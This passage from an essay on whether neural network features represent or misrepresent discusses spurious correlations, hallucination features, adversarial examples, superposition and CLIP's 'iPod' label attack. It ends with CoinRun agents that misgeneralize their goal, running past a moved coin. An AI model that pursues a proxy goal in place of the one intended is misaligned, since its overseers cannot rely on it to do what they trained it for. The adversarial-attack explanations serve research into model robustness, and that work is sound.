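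Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. The researchers pasted patches into some photographs of malignant lesions for retraining and testing. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the group with the lowest accuracy, rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent.

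The improvement is smaller than it looks, because accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent. The average of the accuracies on benign and malignant lesions without patches rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 per cent. The new last layer mostly answered "malignant" more often, and was hardly better at distinguishing the lesions. In the same researchers' figures for Waterbirds, the average for birds on land rose from 86.2 to 94.1 per cent, so there the new layer was clearly better at telling the birds apart. A higher score for the worst group is therefore weak evidence for the misuse reading if accuracy on the other groups falls much.

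Le and colleagues also used heat maps to see which part of a photograph activated each neuron in the second-to-last layer. Some neurons responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas, and retraining the last layer gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and the retrained layer kept some of these. The researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

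The mixed neurons fit neither of the cow networks. A new last layer can only change how much a neuron counts, and can't separate its response to patches from its response to lesions. Suppose a mixed neuron pushes the output towards "benign". In training, that push was right both when the lesion looked harmless and when there was a patch. On the broad-content reading, the neuron's content is "harmless-looking lesion or patch", which fits its activations. But both responses were useful because the lesion was benign, so on a consumer-based theory the neuron's content is "benign" and its response to a patch beside a cancer is an error. The error reading is better supported here than it was for Waterbirds.

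### Gender in a classifier of professions

Researchers can also remove individual features instead of fitting a new last layer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. On test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and the person's gender 87.4 per cent.

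The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in the language model. They then estimated how much the classifier's performance depended on each feature by approximating the effect of setting it to zero. This picked out 67 important features. They examined the text that activated each one most strongly and the words whose probabilities it changed, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.

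| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In balanced data, answers unrelated to gender would match it 50 per cent of the time, so removing the gender features eliminated nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender. The further training used only the original biographies of male professors and female nurses. Although gender still predicted profession perfectly in those biographies, the classifier could learn the professions because the gender features were gone.

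The misuse reading has better support here than on Waterbirds. The language model learned to predict text before anyone trained the classifier, and a gender feature helps with many predictions unrelated to nurses, such as whether "he" or "she" comes next. So the feature's function in the language model gives it the content "woman", or something close to it. When the feature activates for a female professor, it represents her correctly, and the error occurs when the classifier uses it to predict that she is a nurse.

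The result is about the 55 features as a group and does not show that each one represents gender. The researchers chose the features by judging from examples what each one probably represented, so they could have removed a mixed feature along with the rest, and they would have had difficulty judging a feature that tracked a predictive pattern people can't see. When they tried the same procedure with single neurons, they could interpret essentially none of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the removal using autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts and reports a further 1.7 per cent gain in accuracy on professions, so the original set of features had evidently missed something the classifier used.

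### Familiar names and false answers

A familiar name can be a spurious correlate, as grass is, when a language model makes up an answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. If a question is about someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal. They don't suppress it for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated related "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

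They also examined a false answer that the model gave without any intervention. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

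Anthropic calls such cases a "misfire" in which the feature suppresses the refusal incorrectly, which is the wording of the error reading. Whether that is right depends on what the feature represents, and there are at least three candidates:

- **The name is familiar.** This was true of Karpathy.
- **The model can recall facts about this person.** This was probably true as well, since the paper it named was in his field.
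- **The model can answer this question.** This was false.

So the feature was wrong about Karpathy only if it represents something about the particular question. Anthropic's general description covers a different case, in which the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In that case, an active feature would be right if it represents that the name is familiar, but wrong if it represents that the model knows facts about the person.

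Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open language models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. Some features were active almost exclusively for known entities and others for unknown ones. This doesn't settle whether the features represent the model's ability to recall facts about an entity or the frequency of its name, because a model can usually recall more facts about entities whose names appear often in its training text.

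Their interventions give better evidence, because they show what the later layers do with the features. Raising the activity of the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while raising the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. The features also affected attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another. Heads that fetch facts from the position of a name attended to the name more when the researchers raised the known-entity feature, and less when they raised the unknown-entity feature.

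Looking up facts about an entity succeeds only if the model has stored some, however familiar the name is. A consumer-based theory therefore supports reading the feature as "the model can recall facts about this entity" rather than "the name is familiar". The history of training fits this reading too, because Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, before its developers trained it to refuse questions it couldn't answer. Refusing therefore can't be what first shaped the features, but controlling how the model looks up facts could be. A producer-based theory may still support the familiarity reading, unless the stored facts themselves help to activate the feature.

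There is also a reason to rule out "the model can answer this question" as what the features in Gemma represent. Ferrando and colleagues measured them at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the name. The model processes text from left to right, so its state at that point can't depend on later words. In their prompts for recalling facts, the name came before the words that specified which fact to give, so the feature could not represent whether the model could recall that fact. If such a model can recall two facts about a film and invents a third, the known-entity feature is correct and the later layers infer too much from it. In the question about Karpathy, the word "paper" came before the name, so the features in Claude could have depended on it, and the error reading remains possible there.

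The case for misuse would be stronger if the model also carried a separate sign that it was about to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, the feature is more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This signal is much weaker than the information the Waterbirds network carried about its birds.

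*Contrastive Projection* (2026) found that, for invented people and places, a model's internal state held nothing about the entity beyond the words of its name, so a later layer could in principle detect that facts were missing. But the spread of probabilities over possible answers did not show that they were missing. The model was almost as confident about the height of the fictional Mount Silverhorn as about that of the real Mount Cook. Even where a sign of ignorance exists, later layers may not use it. A forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, makes this point about researchers who find a property in a model's activations and assume that the model acts on it.

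Familiarity can't be the whole explanation of false answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, and measured each scientist's fame by the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In every setting, models did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, and one model's rate of false answers fell from 34.19 to 17.40 per cent. They should have done worse if fame simply made them overconfident. Models probably have more information about famous scientists, which helps them reject a wrong one, so familiarity could still cause false answers when a name is familiar but the model has little information about the person.

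Invented names make a cleaner test, because a model can have no facts about a person who doesn't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of such names. The experiment recorded the models' answers but not which features were active. Any known-entity feature that was active for those names was in error if it represents available facts or familiarity with the whole name, but not if it represents something as broad as "resembles a familiar name".

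## Do adversarial examples make features misrepresent?

People can see the grass behind a cow, but hardly anyone notices the change that turns a photograph into an adversarial example. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) describes a picture of a panda that a network labelled correctly until a change that people could not detect led it to label the picture "gibbon". Suppose the change activated a gibbon feature. The picture contains no gibbon and nothing in it looks like one, so it seems obvious that the feature misrepresents the picture.

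Whether it is right depends on how the change activated the feature. The change may have added a faint pattern that correlates with gibbons in ordinary photographs. Or it may have activated the feature through the way the network packs its features together, without adding any such pattern.

### How a small change can flip an answer

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier multiplies each by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the products. It labels the photograph "horse" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A person wouldn't notice if every value changed by 0.01. If each value moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.03. If every change pushes the total in the same direction,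 it moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1.54, which is enough to raise a total of −1 to 0.54. If the classifier turns totals into probabilities as word2vec does, the probability of "horse" rises from 27 to 63 per cent.

Small effects can also build up through the layers of a real network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) accept in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this makes attacks possible, but argue that we still have to explain why a network is sensitive to some changes and not others. We also need that explanation to decide whether a feature misrepresented the picture.

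### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial changes exploit real regularities in photographs. They use "feature" for any function that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network has an internal state that tracks it. Here, "pattern" replaces their term to avoid confusion with features inside a network.

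Their definitions cover a task with two categories, where the label *y* is 1 or −1. They scale each pattern *f* to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

- A pattern is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is at least some positive number ρ.
- A pattern is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst alteration that the definition allows. For each picture, one takes the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) over all permitted alterations δ. The average of these values must be at least some positive number γ.

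For example, suppose a pattern based on a horse's outline always has the value 1 or −1, and agrees with the label on 90 per cent of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If small alterations can reverse it on another 5 per cent of pictures, the average falls only to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so the pattern is robustly useful. A faint texture might also score 0.8 on ordinary pictures, but if a small alteration can reverse it on every picture, its average falls to −1. The texture is then useful but not robustly useful, and ordinary training does not favour the outline over it.

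To test whether networks use such fragile patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, because a clear photograph of a dog may be labelled "horse". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and with a restricted version of ImageNet.

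| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new categories chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new category for each old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because the new categories are random, the visible shape of a dog is almost no guide to the label, so the network has to learn mainly from the alterations. These may still contain some visible information. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust patterns in the alterations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy.

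The test with fixed new categories avoids this problem. If every dog carries the label "horse", a network that relies on the shape of a dog does well in training but classifies normal dogs as horses. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent therefore means that the fragile patterns often outweighed the visible ones. According to Buckner, Eric Wallace objected that the new network was merely copying the first, since the first network's outputs had determined the labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only fragile patterns could have carried the information.

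These results favour the broad-content reading. Suppose a horse feature responds to both a horse's outline and a faint texture that goes with horses, because both responses lowered the loss in training. When someone adds the texture to a photograph of a dog, the feature responds to it as it was trained to. If the feature's content includes the texture, the activation is correct because the texture is present, though the label "horse" is still wrong. The label surprises people because they can't see the texture, but that doesn't make the feature's response a mistake.

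Under a consumer-based theory, the feature may still misrepresent the dog. If it serves only to produce the answer "horse", it represents horses and is wrong about the dog, just as the simpler cow network's grass feature was wrong about the empty meadow. Ilyas and colleagues also measured accuracy and did not examine individual features. Their experiment is evidence against the idea that the network responded to meaningless noise, but concluding that a feature was correct also requires a theory of content.

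*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, the patterns would be easier to name, but the dispute about the cow's outline would return. An altered picture of a truck might contain marks like whiskers without containing any whiskers. A feature that responds to those marks would be wrong about the picture if it represents whiskers, but not if it represents whisker-like marks.

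### Adversarial examples without predictive patterns

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran (2019) produced adversarial examples for one CIFAR-10 network that hardly ever fooled other networks of the same design. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed new labels, using these examples and ordinary adversarial ones.

| Result | Ordinary examples | Nakkiran's examples |
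|---|---|---|
| Fooled the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal pictures after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels on normal pictures | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, so it gave most normal pictures the shifted label. The alterations had fooled the first network, but the new one learned almost nothing about the categories from them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile patterns cause all adversarial examples, and their original paper says other causes are possible.

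Nakkiran gives another example in which the data contain no fragile patterns. A network learned to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A very simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel, where black and white are 2 apart. But a large network that had learned nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a network that resisted attack, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels. Training favoured responses that separated particular mislabelled images from their neighbours, but the same responses to new images were by-products.

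Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not depend on adding or removing predictive patterns. They tested adversarial pictures by making changes such as flipping, cropping and slightly rotating them. A real pattern in the data should usually survive these changes, because the network was trained on pictures that had undergone them. Pictures from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time, whereas 85.7 per cent of those designed not to fool other networks returned to their correct label. They also found that weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated predictive patterns. They expect real cases to lie on a continuum, so one altered picture may involve both.

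Nakkiran also criticises the definition of a fragile pattern as too loose, because for every robust pattern one can construct a fragile pattern that agrees with it on all ordinary data. The same difficulty arises with "horse" and "horse or cow at night" when the training set contains no cows at night. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows some artificial patterns, but say their experiments rule these out, because a network that learned from them would not have done well on normal pictures. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition alone does, but Nakkiran's examples show that one can't extend that claim to every adversarial picture.

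### Interference between features

If adversarial examples are bugs, something inside the network must still cause them, and interference between features is a leading candidate. A layer of 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one.

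Suppose later layers read the activity of feature *j* by measuring how far the layer's state points in that feature's direction. If every direction has length 1, Stevinson and colleagues give the result as

readout of *j* = *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × (overlap of *i* with *j*)

Here *a*ⱼ is the feature's own strength, and the sum covers all the other features. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions.

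Suppose the horse feature counts as active when its readout is above 0.5. In an ordinary photograph of a truck, its own strength is 0, but two other features have a strength of 0.3 and overlap with it by 0.2 each. Each adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the readout, for a total of 0.12, so the horse feature stays inactive. If someone alters the photograph so that ten such features have a strength of 0.3, they add 0.6 and the horse feature becomes active. If half of the overlaps were −0.2 instead, the contributions would cancel out. The alteration therefore has to raise a combination of features whose contributions add up, which ordinary pictures rarely do.

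Most of the theories that disagreed about the cow at night support treating this case as an error. Training favoured the feature's response to either horses or their outlines, and the altered picture contains neither. The ten other features played no part in the feature's success. Gorton and Lewis explain that networks can also learn thresholds that suppress small amounts of interference, so in such a network training worked against this kind of response. For the activation to be correct, the feature would have to represent something like "horse, or any mixture of other features whose overlaps add up to more than 0.5". That content describes how the network went wrong without explaining how it succeeded.

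Whether the error reading or the misuse reading applies depends on how one defines a feature's activation. If a feature is active to the degree that the weighted sum is high, the horse feature was active and the error reading applies. This definition matches what later layers receive, since a layer that reads only the horse feature's direction gets 0.6 whether the cause is a horse or interference. If activation instead means the feature's own strength, which stayed at 0, the horse feature was never active and later layers misread the other ten features, which is a version of the misuse reading.

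### Experiments on interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment by training small networks to compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When more of the numbers were zero, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

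The relation also held in reverse, since the small networks used less superposition when Gorton and Lewis trained them on adversarial examples. In one comparison, a network trained this way had about half as much average interference as an ordinary one. However, some of these networks resisted attack better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

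The researchers could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders. These reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also counted how many autoencoder features were active near the end of the ordinary network. On average, normal pictures activated about 126 features, pictures from a weaker attack 128, and pictures from a strong attack about 351. Interference would produce this large rise under the strong attack, but an attack that added many faint predictive patterns might produce it too.

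Stevinson and colleagues tested the cause more directly with a small network that had to pick the category with the most evidence. They could calculate the correct answer for any altered input, so they could check whether an alteration had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, and so no need for overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. In networks with fewer dimensions, the successful attacks closely matched those their formula predicted, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

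They then put a narrow layer before the output of several image classifiers. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between these categories predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The network with two dimensions labelled 58.7 per cent of normal pictures correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for the one with ten, so the clearest evidence comes from a severely restricted network. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

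Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can also have other causes. Their main experiments concern the directions that represent output categories. The same interference may affect a horse feature in the middle of a network, but researchers first have to find that feature, and the methods for finding features are imperfect.

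### Why it is hard to tell the causes apart

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture designed to fool one network also fools others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to fragile patterns that different networks learn from similar data. Crawford and colleagues use a similar idea. They test whether an alteration also changes the answers of four other networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If it does, they infer that the alteration manipulated predictive patterns.

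However, attacks that exploit interference can also transfer between networks. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks on one network fooled another 5 per cent of the time when the parts of the input varied independently. They transferred 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way. Interference could therefore activate a horse feature wrongly in both networks. Transfer is evidence that the networks share a weakness, but that weakness may be in how they arrange their features.

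Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain why networks learn from pictures that look mislabelled. They propose that the alterations carry mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these mixtures, but they did not test this. If they are right, a network's success after such training doesn't show that each feature responded correctly to a pattern in the altered picture.

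Removing fragile patterns from the data is also difficult. Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures meant to keep only the patterns an attack-resistant network uses, and a network trained on them in the normal way resisted attack much better than usual. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and tested the network with a fairly strong attack, it answered correctly only 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained on adversarial examples. They argue that the supposedly robust pictures still contained fragile patterns. This supports the idea that fragile patterns matter, but it also means nobody had fully separated them from the robust ones.

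### Patterns that a user could learn to interpret

Buckner thinks the debate over whether networks detect real patterns or noise leaves out a third possibility, that some of the patterns are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic effect of an instrument's interaction with the world. For example, when a train passes, the Doppler effect changes the pitch a listener hears. Someone who doesn't know about the effect may conclude that the horn itself changed. A weather forecaster who understands it can use similar shifts to estimate how fast something is approaching.

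Buckner's closest comparison is with the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot marks where the jump is but distorts the signal's value there. It could help someone time a heartbeat, but mislead someone who needs the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker.

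If a feature behaves like the overshoot, whether it is correct depends on what it is supposed to indicate. Under a function-based theory, we can determine this from how training shaped the later layers to use the feature. The feature is correct if they use it to locate the jump, but it misrepresents the signal's value if they use it as a measure of that value.

Interference fits Buckner's description of an artefact fairly well, because it comes from the way a network packs its features together. An engineer who knew the strengths and overlaps of the ten other features could subtract 0.6 from the horse feature's readout and conclude that the picture showed no horse. But the network's later layers act on the uncorrected 0.6, so the engineer's correction doesn't make the readout correct for the network.

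Buckner suggests looking for artefacts by training networks of many designs on the same data. A pattern they all detect is less likely to be an artefact of one design. The results on transfer weaken this method, because separate networks trained on similar data can develop similar overlaps and hence the same artefact. Buckner also recognises that researchers don't know which aspects of the design to vary until they know which ones produce artefacts.

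### The same mistake in different networks

Egan's account of an adder bases its mistakes on the mathematical function it computes. More generally, she holds that what a computational system really represents is the inputs and outputs of such a function, and that talk of edges or horses is an optional summary that people add. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses adversarial examples against this view. The argument runs as follows:

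1. If mathematical contents explain a system's failures, its failures should vary with those contents. When someone's hand overshoots a cup because the brain miscalculated a distance, a larger error in the calculation should produce a larger overshoot.
2. Adversarial examples transfer, so different networks often make the same mistake about the same picture.
3. These networks have different weights and often different designs, so their mathematical contents differ.
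4. The shared mistake therefore does not vary with the mathematical contents, and they cannot explain it.
5. The explanations that researchers actually propose refer to things in the world and how they look, so contents about the world are more than an optional summary.

Facchin adds that engineers knew exactly what function these networks compute, yet adversarial examples surprised them. This part of the argument is weak, because someone can know a function's definition without having worked out its value for every input.

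The results on interference also cast doubt on step 4. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if the feature directions in one of their simple networks are a rotated version of those in another, the same attacks work best on both. The two networks have different weights but the same overlaps between features. In the experiments, attacks transferred more as these overlaps became more similar. Shared mistakes can therefore vary with a mathematical property that the networks have in common. Egan could use this property in her explanation, although it concerns relations between internal states rather than the numbers that any one state represents.

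She could also appeal to the environment, which her account allows in an explanation. Facchin replies that adversarial examples transfer even between networks with different training sets. But different sets of ordinary photographs can share the same correlations, such as the one between a texture and horses. Facchin's argument establishes that the weights of one network are not enough to explain a mistake that many networks share, but not that the explanation has to include what the networks represent in the world.

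### People and adversarial images

Buckner also reports evidence that people are not entirely immune to adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues altered images in a way that fooled people who had limited time to look. Zhou and Firestone showed people several kinds of adversarial images and asked which label from a list a computer would choose. The participants' guesses matched the network's labels at a rate well above chance.

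Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks have never learned to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud may look like a dog without appearing to be one. A feature that represents a doglike appearance would be correct about the cloud, even though the label "dog" would be wrong. This supports the broad-content reading for images in which people can find some resemblance to the network's answer.

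The evidence is limited, however, because guessing what a computer will answer is different from seeing the object that way, and Facchin notes that people resist adversarial changes in normal conditions. People also misperceive things, so a response they share with a network may be a shared error. If a brief glimpse of an altered picture makes someone see a dog where there is a cat, we would ordinarily say that the person made a mistake, not that their perception of dogs had always included such cats.

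### An apple with the word "iPod" on it

Some changes that fool a network are easy to see. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some of CLIP's neurons respond to the written name of a thing as well as to pictures of it. When they attached a label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

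Suppose one neuron responds both to iPods and to the written word "iPod". On the error reading, it represents iPods and is wrong about the apple labelled "iPod". But "iPod or the word 'iPod'" is a much less arbitrary content than "horse or cow at night". Responding to cows at night raised the loss, whereas responding to the written word probably lowered it, because a picture that contains the word is likely to have a caption that mentions iPods. Responding to the device was useful for the same reason, so a single content, such as "this picture has something to do with iPods", covers both responses, and it is arguably true of the labelled apple.

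The mistake then occurs when someone uses CLIP to identify objects. The user supplies a list of possible labels, and the network picks the one that best matches the picture. A caption can match well even if the object isn't an iPod, so the misuse reading applies to how people use the answer. The network may still be partly wrong, since a good caption would probably mention the apple too. If engineers trained CLIP further to name objects, on photographs where written words were often misleading, later layers might come to use the neuron as a sign of the device itself. A consumer-based theory would then support the error reading, even if the neuron responded to the apple exactly as before.

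## Do features represent the world or what earned reward in training?

CLIP's neuron probably came to respond to the written word "iPod" as well as to the device because both responses lowered the loss. One could generalise from this case that a feature represents whatever made its activation useful in training, called its reward-relative content, rather than iPods or horses as such.

### Content defined by reward

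To define this exactly, hold the rest of the network fixed as it was at some point in training, and compare what happens in a situation *s* when the feature is on and when it is off:

gain(*s*) = expected reward in *s* with the feature on − expected reward in *s* with the feature off

If training used a loss, the gain from a feature is the loss with the feature off minus the loss with it on. The feature's reward-relative content is the set of situations in which the gain was positive. An activation is correct if it occurs in one of those situations, and otherwise it misrepresents the input. If different stages of training rewarded different things, we also have to specify which stage counts. For an input that never occurred in training, we have to ask what the gain would have been under the same scoring.

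Whether an activation counts as an error depends on how much a "situation" includes. In the set of 1,000 pictures with ten cows at night, the feature was active on 45 horses and 8 cows pictured at night. If all dark, plain outlines count as one situation, activation helped on average, so the feature was right about all 53 animals and the disjunction problem returns. To avoid this, a situation has to include everything the reward depended on, such as the label in the file. "Expected" then covers only chance, for example the network's random choice among several candidate outputs. Each of the eight cows is now a separate situation in which activation raised the loss, so those eight activations are errors.

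The view that features represent what earned reward in training resembles the claim that a frog's signal represents food rather than flies, but it is broader. On this view, the signal represents anything that made snapping worthwhile. The signal is still in error when a pellet triggers it, because snapping at a pellet gains the frog nothing.

### Donkeys labelled "horse"

Suppose we now add 30 pictures of donkeys, all mislabelled "horse", to the 1,000. The feature is active on 28 of them and responds to the original pictures as before. The network still answers "horse" exactly when the feature is active.

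| Pictures | Number | Feature active | Errors if it represents "horse" | Errors if its content is reward-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 500 | 490 | 10 | 10 |
| Cows by day | 490 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cows at night | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Donkeys labelled "horse" | 30 | 28 | 28 | 2 |
| Total | 1,030 | 536 | 56 | 30 |

The feature's 28 activations on donkeys are errors if it represents horses, but correct if it represents what training rewarded. The reverse is true of its failure to activate on two donkeys, because activating would have lowered the loss on them too. The missed horses and the activations on cows are errors on both views. Defining the feature's content by what training rewarded therefore changes which responses count as errors, but some responses are still errors.

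Suppose someone creates an adversarial example by slightly altering a daytime photograph of a cow, which activates the feature and raises the network's probability for "horse" from 0.10 to 0.95. The correct label is still "cow", so the loss rises from about 0.11 to about 3.00. The activation is wrong both about horses and about what earns reward. It would be right about reward only if the altered picture had been in the training set with the label "horse", like the altered dog pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used to train their networks.

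A failure can therefore support the view that a feature represents what earned reward only if the scoring in training didn't match the property in the world and the feature followed the scoring. The donkeys meet this condition. A cow at night that the network calls a horse does not, because that answer never lowered the loss. An empty meadow that a network calls a cow doesn't either, unless some training pictures of empty meadows were labeled "cow".

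Even the donkeys give only weak support. If the feature represents "horse or donkey", it still makes the same 30 errors, and that description doesn't mention reward. The network receives only pictures, so it can follow the labels only by responding to something visible in them. A description that doesn't mention reward will therefore always be available, though it may be awkward.

### Agents that ran past the coin

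Researchers have tested reinforcement learning agents by separating a reward from something that had always accompanied it in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin beside a wall at the far right. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

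The agents sometimes picked up the coin because it lay in their path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent, a difference that may only reflect better dodging. More varied training largely prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere.

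These agents' failure when the coin was moved does not support the view that their features represent what earned reward rather than coins. The internal state that made an agent run right might represent that the coin is ahead, that the level continues to the right, or that running right will raise the reward. All three were true together in training, but once the agent has passed a moved coin, only the second is true. The state is then wrong whether it represents the coin or the reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such cases from a badly specified reward, because their agents scored poorly on the same reward that had trained them.

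Different parts of one network can also respond to different things. These agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "being at the wall is good".

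### Detecting a coin and pursuing it

An agent that ignores coins may still detect them. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. Features in its third layer responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and its value estimate, roughly the chance of completing the level, depended on these features. The same agent runs past the coin when someone moves it, although that test used levels from a slightly different version of the game.

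Hilton and colleagues report two cases in which a feature detected an object that was not there. A coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, and the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step. A buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Neither change lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

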